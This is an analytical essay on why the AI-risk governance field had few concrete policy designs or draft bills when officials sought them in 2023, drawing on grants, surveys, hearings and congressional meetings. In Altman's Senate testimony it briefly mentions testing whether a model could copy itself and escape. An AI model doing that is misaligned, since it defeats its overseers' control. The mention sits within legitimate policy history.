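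Clark and Hadfield wrote *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) for governments. They thought public agencies were too slow and too short of money to keep up with AI, and that industry could not be trusted to regulate itself. In their scheme, a government would decide what outcome it wanted, such as a given level of safety. Private regulators would compete to sell oversight that achieved it, and every AI company would have to buy from one of them. The government would supervise the regulators.

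Clark and Hadfield took seriously the objection that companies would shop around for a lenient regulator. Two of their four case studies, the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, are failures of this sort of arrangement. Their worked example was attacks that fool the AI in commercial drones. Deciding what outcome a government should demand is much harder for a general-purpose model, which can write both poems and malware. The idea was still under discussion when governments began asking for proposals. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) criticized the debate for focusing on a list of new harms and overlooking how AI would disrupt older aims of regulation, such as stable finance and safe health care.

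### How far ten proposals had got

Green-Lowe illustrates the difference between an idea and a design. "The government could require owners of advanced AI chips to register their location" is an idea. A design based on it could be a proposal that the Department of Energy hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse annual reports on where all the chips of two named models are. By that standard, few of the field's better-known works were designs.

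Seven other proposals show the range. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed in 2021 that governments systematically measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Toby Shevlane argued in 2022 for "structured access", in which developers let people use a model through a controlled online service without giving them the model itself. CSET's Saif Khan recommended in 2021 that the United States and its allies restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips. Green-Lowe credits the Institute for Law & AI with a 2021 proposal that the government promise not to prosecute AI companies under antitrust law for meeting to agree on safety standards.

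The Centre for Long-Term Resilience pressed for a commitment on nuclear command systems. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, recommended norms for publishing research that others might misuse. Several organisations connected with effective altruism sent the European Commission comments on its draft AI Act.

| Work | Who would act | What it left undecided | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
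| Brundage and colleagues, on audits | Developers and others | Who audits, by what method, at whose expense | 1 |
| O'Keefe and colleagues, on windfall profits | AI companies | Distribution, enforcement, contract wording | Between 1 and 2 |
| Clark and Hadfield, on private regulators | Governments | What outcome to demand of general-purpose models | Between 1 and 2 |
| Whittlestone and Clark, on monitoring | Governments | What an alarming measurement should trigger | Between 1 and 2 |
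| Shevlane, on structured access | Developers | Any legal duty to do it | Between 1 and 2 |
| Khan, on chip-making machines | The United States and allies | Whether the allies would agree | 2 |
| Antitrust waiver | US Justice Department | The text of the waiver | 1 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, on nuclear command | British government | How to check that other states do the same | 1 |
| Partnership on AI, on publication | Researchers and developers | Any penalty for ignoring the norms | 1 |
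| Comments on the AI Act | European Union | Little about the form, since the Commission had already chosen it | 3, on the Commission's text |

The levels are judgements, and someone else might place a work half a step higher or lower. But none of the ten works contains an original bill. The field came closest to legal text where the European Commission had already written some. The most developed American proposal was about chip exports, on which the US government acted in October 2022. That proposal would not have helped an official who wanted to know how to test a new model before release.

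It was possible to draft AI legislation before 2023. In 2019, members of Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required companies to assess automated decision systems for bias and other harms.

It is less clear how much the missing legal text mattered, because a good report can become a bill quickly if its author helps draft it. The physicist Ash Carter, the outside expert who helped draft the 1991 law on Soviet nuclear weapons, arrived with a report rather than a bill. According to Muehlhauser, Carter briefed Senators Nunn and Lugar that November, then stayed with three of their aides to begin the text. Nunn recalled that they built a consensus among senators within three or four weeks.

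Carter, however, was asking for money to secure weapons, which is simpler than setting up a regulator. When Green-Lowe's group drafted its bill on frontier AI, congressional offices kept asking which department would run the new office. The obvious candidate was NIST, the American standards agency, but its staff told the group that the agency did not regulate anybody and did not want to start. The group concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office, and Senator Mitt Romney reached the same conclusion in December 2024. Green-Lowe says a review of the academic literature would not have revealed the problem, because NIST's preferences hardly appear there. An official who picked up one of the 2020 papers in spring 2023 would still have faced all such questions.

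### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Grants are a better guide to priorities than papers, because they show what somebody was willing to pay for. In December 2020 Muehlhauser sorted Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants into four kinds:

- research on how AI may develop and which intermediate goals are worth pursuing, for example at GovAI
- research and advocacy for goals that already looked good
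- building up the field, through scholarships, career advice and institutions
- training and advice for governments and companies, for example from CSET and the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank

The word "advocacy" appears in only one of these, and there it was for a narrow cause. Open Philanthropy wanted more work on "high assurance", meaning strong evidence that an AI system will behave as intended, and wider awareness of how hard such evidence is to get. To that end, it funded work by the researcher Andrew Lohn and a report by Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, and her colleagues.

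Muehlhauser also listed all 37 grants since 2015 that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for AI governance, with a guess at how much of each one went to it. Sorted by recipient, they look like this:

| Recipients | Grants | Grants that were over 90% for AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, research institutes, think tanks, consultancies, OpenAI and the World Economic Forum | 25 | 18 |
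| The Wilson Center | 3 | 3 |
| Scholarships, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours | 4 | 1 |
| Groups that also campaign: the Future of Life Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation | 5 | 0 |

None of the 22 grants that were almost entirely for AI governance went to a group that mainly campaigns. The Future of Life Institute, which did campaign, received four grants, but Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35% of each supported governance work of any kind.

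This count of grants gives a poor idea of how the money was distributed. CSET's first grant was $55 million. The grant is in the top row of the table, but Clarke's overview classed most of CSET's output as policy development, advocacy and research on how to reach particular goals, with little on the broadest strategic questions. So one of Open Philanthropy's largest sums for AI governance bought fairly practical work, much of it about chips, skilled workers and competition with China.

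The list also stops in 2020. By July 2021, Open Philanthropy was advertising a fellowship to help people get into American technology policy, so the effort to place people in government was growing in the two years before ChatGPT.

A lack of money does not seem to have held advocacy back. Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that since about 2015 he had struggled to find enough grants worth making, and had spent more slowly than he wanted. He blamed a shortage of suitable people and uncertainty about goals, whereas Green-Lowe blames the funders. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, his summary of a series of seven posts, he argues that the major funders employ mostly academic researchers and so fail to see the value of advocacy, and that they judge applications too informally. Most of those funders had turned his group down, so he had a grievance. But his explanation is compatible with Muehlhauser's,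 because a grant-maker who knows few lobbyists will find few worth funding.

### Little lobbying and little drafting

People often confuse two separate complaints about these years, that the field did little advocacy and that it did little policy development. A group can lobby hard for a vague idea, as the nuclear command example shows, or write a complete bill without showing it to anyone.

American charity law may explain some of the shortage of lobbying. Donations to ordinary charities paid for most of the research, and they can fund only a small amount of direct political work. But the law lets a charity publish research that argues for a position if it sets out the facts fairly. Green-Lowe concludes that a charity can say which of two designs is better and describe it in detail. The rules can explain why a research institute didn't lobby Congress, but not why it didn't write out the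 details of a licence.

The evidence on policy development is more direct. In a July 2021 reply to *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, the commenter weeatquince described having recently asked people at organisations such as GovAI, CSET, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk about gaps that a policy research project might fill. The commenter used "policy research" to mean choosing intermediate goals and working out which policies would achieve them. People answered, "time and time again", that nobody was doing it, that it was a job for some other organisation, or that it was "a key bottleneck that no-one was working on". This is one person's summary of private conversations, but it was written well before the rush of 2023 and before people began looking for someone to blame.

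The same commenter had found the work fairly easy. Some modest policies, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software, followed from the goal that the people in charge should be well equipped to make decisions in a crisis. Muehlhauser answered that even goals like making government better informed about AI lacked consensus, in some cases because people thought those goals would not matter much.

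The literature suggests the same. The examples of useful work that Muehlhauser listed in 2020 range from studies of chip supply chains to newsletters and career guides, and include no draft law. Maas's review, *Advanced AI governance*, found more work on the problem itself than on proposals, even though it includes papers from the year after ChatGPT, when people were writing proposals quickly. The imbalance was probably greater before ChatGPT.

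The field did little policy development or advocacy before 2023. The shortage of policy development mattered more that year, because officials were by then asking for ideas. A group with a finished policy design would have needed much less lobbying than usual to get a hearing.

### Counting heads in 2025

The figure quoted most often in this dispute comes from Green-Lowe, who counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in American AI governance in 2025, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He used organisations' websites, with some help from LinkedIn, and classed people by job title, so that a "policy analyst" was a researcher and a "communications director" an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups in proportion. Where it was unclear whether someone worked on AI governance, he made what he called a snap judgement.

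The exact ratio of researchers to advocates depends on whom he left out, but researchers are well ahead in every version considered here. He excluded government employees, most professors, and everyone doing technical safety research. He also excluded the ten people at his own organisation, which was running out of money. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Counting them as researchers, while still excluding his own ten staff, would raise the ratio to 4.0. He left out British institutes too, although GovAI alone had 32 researchers and much of their work applied to the United States.

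Green-Lowe did not publish the list of names, because some organisations prefer not to be known for working on AI risk. He offered to show it to critics he trusted.

Researchers also brief officials, so Green-Lowe recalculated the ratio on the assumption that every researcher spends a tenth of the week on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a professional. The ratio then drops to about 180 to 65, or 2.8. Readers questioned whether his count of 299 technology lobbyists measured influence, and the same question applies to the headcount for his own side. Green-Lowe agreed that total spending would be a better measure but said he did not have the figures.

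*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* later repeated the ratio as a fact about "US AI safety", although Green-Lowe had deliberately left out technical safety researchers. The essay also reports that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission about AI as civil society did. That figure does not depend on job titles, but it covers every kind of civil society group, and the risk-focused field was a small part of them.

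None of this is much evidence about 2021. Most of the advocacy groups Green-Lowe said deserved money, including his own, did not exist before 2023. The research side had grown too. Clarke guessed that it had about 60 people worldwide in 2022, while three years later Green-Lowe found more than 250 in the United States alone, using a looser definition. The ratio in 2021 may well have been more lopsided, but nobody seems to have counted at the time.

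The ratio also doesn't measure how much policy development went on in 2021 or 2025. A lawyer who spends all year drafting a licensing bill has a title like "policy analyst" or "fellow", and so counts as a researcher. Green-Lowe thought that perhaps 10% or 20% of the field should be drafting, and that most of the researchers he had counted were not commenting on any particular law. He thought the field had been "absolutely right" to concentrate on research a decade earlier, but had continued to do so for too long.

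### Work that left no public trace

Insiders reply that the public record leaves out most of what matters. The head of CeSIA, the French think tank, estimates that 70% of its work is invisible because it consists of private memos and letters, each sent to a single policymaker. CeSIA's website exists to make the organisation look credible and does not show how its staff spend their days. The same person also guesses that about 90% of policy work inside governments is largely invisible.

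Advisers have good reasons to work privately. Ministers' offices soon stop calling an adviser who publishes every suggestion, and when an idea succeeds, the official usually needs to present it as the government's own. Such private work certainly went on before 2023, but CeSIA's estimate describes a more recent period, when officials were much more interested.

Outsiders cannot judge work they can't see. A reader who works on AI policy in France doubted that the successes CeSIA hinted at had much to do with CeSIA. CeSIA's head largely accepted that such credit is hard to assign, and edited the post to say that the group had been absent from most of the meetings in question. The reader also argued that bad private advice goes uncorrected, because nobody criticises a memo that only one adviser has read. If the memo annoys that adviser, everyone else may lose access without knowing why.

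The most specific evidence for the years before 2023 is Muehlhauser's remark about private work on intermediate goals. That work concerned which goals to pursue, so the remark does not show that the field had unpublished bills. weeatquince was glad to hear of the work but surprised at how little progress it had made, and wanted more of it in public.

There is also reason to doubt that many finished designs were left unpublished. From April 2023 governments were openly asking for them, so anyone who had one had good reason to submit it. Some may have gone privately to officials, as GovAI's memos to the British government did. But GovAI's director was better placed than most to know about private designs, and still complained of a shortage in the annual report for that year.

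Few proposals existed, but that still does not show that the advice to wait was the reason. Four of the people who wrote the Windfall Clause had been part of the 2017 discussion about holding back, and by 2019 they were proposing a schedule of payments down to the percentage point. They stopped short of a contract and said that more work was needed. Perhaps they thought it too early to go further. But a contract also needs a lawyer with time to write it and a company willing to read it, and they may have had neither, so the paper alone is not evidence that they were following the advice to wait.

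## What specialists and lobbyists reported from 2021 to 2023

Papers and grants rarely record why someone with a policy idea never turned it into a design, but people who worked in the field or lobbied for it sometimes explained why. Two surveys also recorded what specialists thought just before and just after officials began asking for proposals.

### Fifty-three goals, a month before ChatGPT

In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent a questionnaire to 229 people it believed knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) replied. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the survey, which was meant to reduce the confusion about goals that Muehlhauser had described in 2020 and 2021.

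Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and which others they would add. They estimated when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe. They were also asked for their "theory of victory", meaning the main way humanity might plan to get through the arrival of transformative AI safely.

*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* uses better or cheaper malaria vaccines as an example of how broad a goal could be. Respondents could support an aim for AI without choosing an agency, a threshold or a penalty, just as somebody can support cheaper vaccines without knowing which factory should make them. The questionnaire therefore covered named ideas, the lowest level of readiness. Five years after Flynn's essay, the field's largest funder was still paying to find out which aims specialists favoured.

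Rethink Priorities announced the survey results on 17 March 2023, three days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The post described the questions, but readers had to request access to the folder containing the answers, and there were rules about sharing its contents. One reader asked why the summary was not in the post. Michael Aird, one of the two people who ran the survey, replied in July that he had approved every request, generally within a day. By then he had opened the folder to anyone with the link, he said, because his sense of the risks and benefits had changed and the folder had reached its limit on individual readers.

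Specialists' ratings of the field's goals were semi-private during the spring when two American agencies asked the public for ideas. Insiders could get the report without difficulty, and two training programmes put it on their reading lists, but a congressional aide would have had to know that the folder existed and then ask for access. The restriction is a small example of caution that continued after the conditions it was meant for had passed, although there is no evidence that officials would have found 53 broad goals very useful.

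### Near-unanimity about companies

GovAI ran a second survey from 26 April to 8 May 2023, in the middle of the rush. It was about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *New Survey* (2023), by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, summarises the findings and lists the 50 statements respondents rated about what AGI companies should do.

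The researchers invited 92 experts, of whom 51 (55%) replied. About half came from AI companies, and the rest mostly from universities, think tanks and non-profits. Respondents scored each proposed practice from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85% agreed with a practice and fewer than 5% disagreed. Some 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and pay outsiders to audit it. The only practice without majority support was telling competitors before deploying a powerful model.

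Three of the 50 statements involved governments. The table sets them beside some that did not.

| What AGI companies should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits before deployment | 1.8 |
| Report accidents and near misses to governments and other companies | 1.7 |
| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
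| Register large training runs with a government in advance | 1.1 |
| Notify a government before deploying a powerful model | 0.9 |
| Notify other AI companies before deploying a powerful model | 0.4 |

Respondents were happy for companies to report accidents to governments, but less keen on companies telling governments about their plans. Distrust of government may explain some of this, but not all of it, because notifying competitors was even less popular. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), the full paper, offers another explanation for the score on registering training runs. The statement deliberately left the "appropriate state actor" unspecified, and the researchers suspected that respondents did not know which one that would be. If they were right, support was weaker partly because nobody had decided which agency would be responsible, which a detailed design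 would have to do.

The statement about notifying governments scored 0.5 for agreement among company employees, 1.5 among academics and 1.0 in civil society. The groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Across all 50 statements, though, company employees expressed more agreement than the other groups.

The high scores are partly a result of vague wording, as the researchers suspected. Respondents rated about 45 statements each in a median of 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement. Nobody told them whether a company should start a practice now or only when it was close to AGI. The statement on pausing left out which capabilities were dangerous enough to justify a pause and what should happen afterward. When a statement named two frameworks for managing risk across a company, a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know". Another statement named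 two security standards and did better, so detail does not always reduce support.

The paper gives a simple account of how such practices become law: companies try them out, best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down, and legislators adopt the standards. The researchers placed their work at the stage where best practices emerge, but added that the stages often overlap and that they hoped to inform regulators too. So in May 2023, leading researchers at GovAI were still establishing which practices had support, while some officials were already looking for legal text.

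GovAI did not ask its respondents whether a law should require any of the 50 practices. The closest evidence is from Muehlhauser, who took part in the survey. A week before it opened, he published his 12 suggestions for American policy, including compulsory independent testing of the most capable models. He wrote that "many experts oppose (or support) each one" of the 12. This was one person's impression, whereas GovAI counted answers, so the two are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that the field agreed on what a responsible company would do, but not on what a government should force it to do.

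The field had also directed much of its work at companies. The Windfall Clause, most of the recommendations in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, and all 50 statements in GovAI's survey were for AI developers. This is a different explanation for the shortage of bills. People who expected a few companies to make the important decisions could have written many practical proposals but none for legislators.

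### The missing work, as an outsider to the field saw it in 2021

The commenter weeatquince, who told Muehlhauser in July 2021 that organisations kept describing policy research as somebody else's job, had helped governments make long-term decisions. Based on that experience, weeatquince expected that a serious attempt by longtermists to choose goals for AI policy would have produced lists of plausible goals, exercises to build agreement on them, studies of possible near futures, and simulations in which people act out a crisis. In the exchange under Muehlhauser's post, weeatquince reported seeing very little of this.

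Muehlhauser mentioned the earlier private efforts but agreed that not much work of this kind was going on at any given time. As a funder of the field, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap, and neither he nor weeatquince could have been influenced by the events of 2023. This makes their exchange better evidence than most later complaints, although weeatquince was considering a policy research project at the time and so had some reason to see a need for one.

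weeatquince suspected that the two of them had different things in mind when they talked about choosing goals. The commenter's standard came from fields such as forestry and risk management, where planners have to set goals for decades they cannot predict. Muehlhauser was looking for goals that were "robustly good to pursue", and wanted research on them to be thorough enough to guide action and convince other people. A goal can be good enough for a forestry plan and still fail that test. The commenter suggested, for example, that any future regulation should be led by experts and focus on outcomes, and thought that few longtermists would object.

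If this diagnosis is right, the demand for confidence held the work back as much as the shortage of people did. The field could have started drafting in 2021 if it had accepted provisional goals. Rethink Priorities did produce a long list of goals in 2022, one of the basic steps that weeatquince had found missing.

### Twelve ideas and no finished design

By April 2023 many people were asking Muehlhauser what the American government should do, so he published his list. He warned that, to his knowledge, none of the ideas had been "worked out in enough detail to allow for immediate implementation". Experts had begun to draft details for most of them. He also said that none had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might turn out to do harm.

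Muehlhauser's warning is good evidence because he had funded AI governance for years and knew about work that outsiders never saw. If a finished design had existed for any of the 12, he would probably have heard of it. He also had little to gain from reporting a shortage of designs, since it reflected poorly on his own grantmaking. He sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares, which is relevant to his views on rules for AI companies but gave him no clear reason to understate how much drafting people had done.

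Readers of Muehlhauser's list soon noticed that it lacked details. The economist Tyler Cowen would accept some of the proposals if officials applied them liberally, but he could not tell how strict the rules on licensing, security and testing would be, or "who exactly is to make the call". The list also proposed restricting access to models through online services, and Cowen asked who would lose access. He was hostile to several of the ideas, but a sympathetic reader also wanted more detail. This reader, who had just been complaining about the lack of good, specific proposals, commented under the EA Forum copy of the list to ask for a separate post on each of the 12.

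Muehlhauser, the head of the field's main governance funder, agreed that the post did not contain enough detail for readers to know "what, exactly, to advocate for". He invited anyone with useful skills, contacts or money to fill in a form if they wanted to develop the ideas or campaign for them. He was, in effect, recruiting people to write policy designs five months after ChatGPT appeared.

The same post contains some evidence that waiting prevented a mistake. A year earlier, Muehlhauser had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research. Recent analyses persuaded him, again weakly, that the subsidies probably did more harm than good because they might bring transformative AI sooner. If Open Philanthropy had paid for a campaign for them in 2022, he might have regretted it by 2023. He added that further analysis could change his mind back, so it is unclear how long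 he would have had to wait for a reliable answer.

### A senator asks for specifics

On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned three witnesses about AI regulation for almost three hours. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor known for criticising the AI industry. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked them to say in plain English which specific rules Congress should adopt, and told them not to answer with general concepts.

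Montgomery wanted Congress to identify the riskiest uses of AI and regulate those, as the European Union was planning to do. She also wanted companies to assess the impact of their systems and be open about how those systems worked. This was a specific proposal, although the European law she pointed to had existed as a draft for two years.

Marcus proposed that AI systems undergo a safety review before wide use, as new medicines do. An agency would keep monitoring systems after release and could order their withdrawal. He also asked for funding for research into safer AI. The comparison to medicines gave the senators a picture of how the review might work but left open what reviewers would test for, so this proposal also lacked a detailed design.

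Altman's answer was the most developed. He wanted a new agency to license any project above a certain level of capability and to withdraw the licence from companies that broke the rules. He also wanted safety standards with tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent auditors to check the results. He named a trigger, an example of a test and a penalty, but did not say how to measure capability, where the line should be or which department would house the agency, so the proposal was between the first level and the second.

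A witness has only a minute or two for such an answer, and any of the three may have had more detail on paper. Even so, the hearing weakens the case that the research-first advice caused the shortage. The advice was for people worried about catastrophic risk, and there is no sign that IBM or Marcus followed it. If it had been the main obstacle, people outside the field should have arrived with something closer to a bill. Like the field, they may have had too little time, because ChatGPT had made a whole class of product urgent within six months.

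### Fifty to seventy meetings in Congress

In the same weeks, Akash Wasil was visiting congressional offices. He had joined the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, that March to work on governance projects, and was helping it respond to a request for comment from NTIA, the telecommunications agency. While writing about a licensing system for frontier models, he began to wonder which part of the government would run it and what officials would think of it.

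Wasil asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance for advice about a trip to meet congressional staff. The vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff, and the few who had did not discuss AI risk with them. Many thought such meetings were important and neglected. Several encouraged him, most found the question confusing, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go. The trip was his own idea, and his employer approved it.

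He sent a short email to the staff who handled technology policy, and was impressed by how many replied. In May and June he held about 50 to 70 meetings, mostly with junior and middle-ranking aides. Many were desperate for someone to explain the basics, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones. Few laughed at the idea of extinction. About one in ten offices was considering introducing its own bill or taking a central part in someone else's.

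"Lots of people asked me if I had draft legislation", Akash recalled in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with hath, a user of LessWrong, which is a discussion site where many people in AI safety write. The aides often wanted a draft of the licensing system from his NTIA response, but he had a paper of more than 20 pages and no bill. He said that next time he would bring draft legislation, because people seemed to take a visitor with a bill more seriously. He would also write much less and carry business cards.

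This is the most direct evidence of what officials wanted in 2023. They were asking for legal text, the third level of readiness, for a policy that the field had only outlined. A commenter who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018, without much success, thought such requests were normal. In the commenter's view, congressional staff expect an outsider to hand them a finished product, and if they dislike any of it, they rewrite parts or throw it away.

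The same commenter doubted that the meetings showed much about Congress as a whole, because a small minority of members have most of the power and the offices that are easiest to visit tend to have the least. Aides in those offices, the commenter said, meet as many people as possible and are good at making each one feel heard. The real negotiation over a bill happens around the chairs of the relevant committees, whom Wasil's account had not mentioned. Wasil agreed that committees mattered a great deal for passing a bill. He had already warned that aides are supposed to be kind and would never accuse a visitor of wasting their time.

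He counted only about four aides, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to move a bill forward. He also found that Congress rarely passes anything, particularly when the parties split control of the House and Senate, as they did then. The people he spoke to wanted a finished bill, but we can't tell from the meetings whether Congress would have passed one.

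Wasil came home thinking that the culture among other AI safety people in Washington was too dismissive of new policy work and had slowed it down considerably. Rumours had spread that he was acting alone, although he had consulted widely first, and he later wished he had put his reasoning in writing. He accepted that the culture came from a reasonable worry that a clumsy newcomer could damage relationships others had spent years building.

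This is some of the best evidence that caution discouraged people from policy work, and it comes from after GPT-4, when the original reasons for holding back had weakened. But Wasil was not impartial. He had faced the disapproval himself, and by the time he told the story he was helping a new advocacy group and recommending donations to it. He disclosed that its founder was a friend. People who thought the trip was a mistake were also less likely to write a long public post about it. And the disapproval had limits, because nobody stopped him from going.

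### Had research produced the requests?

Readers of the dialogue were surprised that most people in AI governance never met policymakers. One assumed the field had plenty of good ideas and only lacked people to carry them out. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compiled reading lists on AI policy, disagreed, writing that until recently governance people had had very few requests to make of governments.

Someone then asked whether this had changed because people had "finally finished doing enough basic strategy research". If that was the reason, the research-first plan had worked, though slightly late.

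Stein-Perlman mostly thought so, and cited the opening of Muehlhauser's list. Muehlhauser wrote there that good goals had been hard to identify two years earlier and that much had changed since, but he did not credit research for the change. He went on to say that people were asking him for ideas because of recent advances in AI and the discussion around them.

Another commenter thought that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were mainly responsible for the change. They had made the subject prominent and respectable, and "suddenly" a number of people in government wanted concrete suggestions. Wasil held a similar view. He didn't think that most public proposals had become much more concrete, and suspected that people were now sharing thoughts they already had. He liked Muehlhauser's list but described it as a set of high-level ideas. By "concrete" he meant something close to the text of a bill, an executive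 order or a treaty.

The timing fits the public-attention explanation better. In November 2022, Rethink Priorities was still asking specialists which broad goals they favoured. Muehlhauser published his list the following April, and ChatGPT is a more obvious cause than any research finding from those five months. But earlier research probably shaped what people asked for once they had an audience. For example, several of Muehlhauser's ideas depended on tracking and controlling advanced chips, and in 2021 he had called CSET's work on the chip supply chain some of the most informative research of recent years.

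Wasil also offered several reasons why so little concrete work existed:

- It is very difficult, and an academic paper leaves more room to be vague.
- A bill has to say what will happen, without a list of considerations that might change the answer.
- Many researchers find the questions dull, such as which agency should do a job.
- The style of the work is unlike what people in the field had learned to enjoy and admire.
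- A bad bill can do more damage than a bad paper, so people discourage beginners from writing one.

Only the last of these closely resembles the advice to wait, and Wasil thought the field had taken that caution too far. The others would have applied even if Flynn had written nothing. They concern the people the field attracted, most of whom liked research and were good at it. Advice to do research first may have attracted such people, but this indirect effect would be very hard to measure.

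Wasil also said that before GPT-4, many people believed they would look strange or crazy if they talked to officials about extinction, though he did not know how true this had been. People who fear ridicule will avoid officials even when they are sure which policy is best, so their silence in those years does not show that they were unsure about policy.

Stein-Perlman thought he knew one person who had been on a good track towards an influential position in government, but left to do research because the field had nothing to ask the American government for. Flynn's plan relied on people like this, who would take up useful posts and wait for instructions. The story is second-hand and concerns a single career. If it is accurate, the lack of proposals also reduced the influence that the field was supposed to be saving.

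### Writing the bill

Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy in 2023. Wasil introduced Larsen to many of the sympathetic aides from his own meetings and helped draft legislation. Larsen wrote down his reasoning and shared it with others in the field, an approach Wasil thought better than his own. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, a short notice, reports that Jason Green-Lowe and his colleague Jakub Kraus had met more than 50 congressional staff and were drafting a model bill. The group published the bill in April 2024, about ten months after Wasil's meetings.

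Green-Lowe later played down the difficulty of writing in legislative format. There are $50 textbooks on how to do it, a useful bill can be three pages long, and Congress has an office of lawyers who tidy the wording. The hard part was making choices. Larsen strongly favoured requiring developers of advanced AI to carry a minimum amount of insurance, but the group never found a satisfactory figure. It would also have had to decide how large a deductible to allow and which kinds of harm the policy should cover. Green-Lowe still listed these as open questions in 2025. A model bill can therefore be written as legal text while some of its parts are still only ideas.

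A new, small organisation produced the model bill within about a year of starting work. The risk-focused field had existed for several years and had about 60 people in 2022, so a shortage of staff can't fully explain why it had no bill of its own. Someone would have had to decide to pay a few people to draft one.

The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier field. Larsen's group could show its drafts to dozens of interested aides, and it learned things from officials that it would not have found in the literature. The drafts would have had far fewer readers in 2019. By 2023 the group also knew what kind of system it wanted to regulate. A team that started in 2018 might have written a bill about self-driving cars or game-playing programs, then had to start again when language models became the dominant technology.

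### Explanations after the fact

In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a long-time reader of LessWrong asked why people worried about AI had not prepared for the wider world to start listening. The reader mostly meant communication with the public, but several replies also apply to policy.

One commenter, who worked at an AI company, had expected concern about AI to become mainstream eventually but was surprised by how suddenly it happened. The commenter had assumed that requests to governments and companies would become more ambitious gradually, as more people were persuaded. With a better forecast, the commenter would have wanted some "huge asks" ready. A field of experienced lobbyists could have made the same mistake about timing just as easily.

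Another respondent defended the earlier choices, arguing that the community had been tiny and that many of its best-known members were already doing useful work, such as founding CSET or writing about AI for a general audience. Nobody knew which policies to ask for, so any plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. For 15 years voters had cared far more about health care and the economy, and there was no sign that this would change so abruptly.

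An organiser of educational projects was harsher, commenting that the movement had "dropped the ball pretty hard on basic prep" because it had few people who did things and many who thought about them. The commenter added that some of the thinkers had discouraged others from trying broad outreach. This complaint matches Wasil's and comes from a different part of the community, though both men advocated the kind of work they said others had neglected.

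Another commenter rejected the question, pointing out that newspapers were covering the risk with some sympathy, polls showed that the public was receptive, and the British government was spending millions of pounds on AI safety. The commenter argued that only someone who would accept nothing less than strict international treaties could call this a complete failure. This reply is convincing about public opinion, for which the field needed clear arguments. It answers the complaint about policy less well, because people who accept the danger will want to know what to do next.

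Someone also raised the problem of hindsight, since people could have prepared for many possible futures and only one happened. The person who had asked the question agreed and added a note at the top saying so. The same warning applies to most of what people said about readiness after March 2023. In hindsight, a draft licensing bill can easily seem the obvious thing to have written in 2019, but a ban on autonomous weapons or a treaty on military AI might have looked just as sensible then.

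Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote that in 2022 he had expected a flood of interest, because AI models were approaching a score on a general knowledge test at which he thought Google would feel threatened, and because well-connected people at a party had seemed newly anxious. He cut back his technical work that year and held one finished paper for months to release it after GPT-4. His projects included an overview of catastrophic risks, a writing competition and a textbook. He forecast the demand correctly, but he prepared for it with explanations of the danger, and none of the projects he listed was a bill.

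## Where the measures of 2022 and 2023 came from

The field had no bill to offer, but governments adopted several measures that resemble its work. The United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. Seven AI companies made safety promises at the White House in July 2023, and that October President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest models. In November 2023 Britain held a summit and announced an institute to test advanced AI. None of these measures needed a vote in a legislature, so research could influence them without anyone first writing it into a bill.

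If a rule resembles a paper, that is weak evidence that the paper influenced it, because people who study the same problem often reach the same answer. Contact between officials and outside experts is better evidence, for example when an official used to work for the group that proposed the rule, or when an outsider admits to helping draft it. But we can rarely tell what would have happened without that contact, since officials tend to hire and consult experts who already agree with them.

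### Controls on chips

The US Commerce Department announced the chip controls on 7 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls them a landmark in US-China relations. It says the controls aimed to deny China the best AI chips, the software to design its own, the machines to make them, and the components to build those machines. American companies would need a licence to sell the chips to China, and Lawfare, a national security law site, noted that officials would presume against granting one.

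CSET is the obvious candidate for a source, because it studied the chip supply chain and in 2021 Saif Khan proposed restricting exports of chip-making machines.

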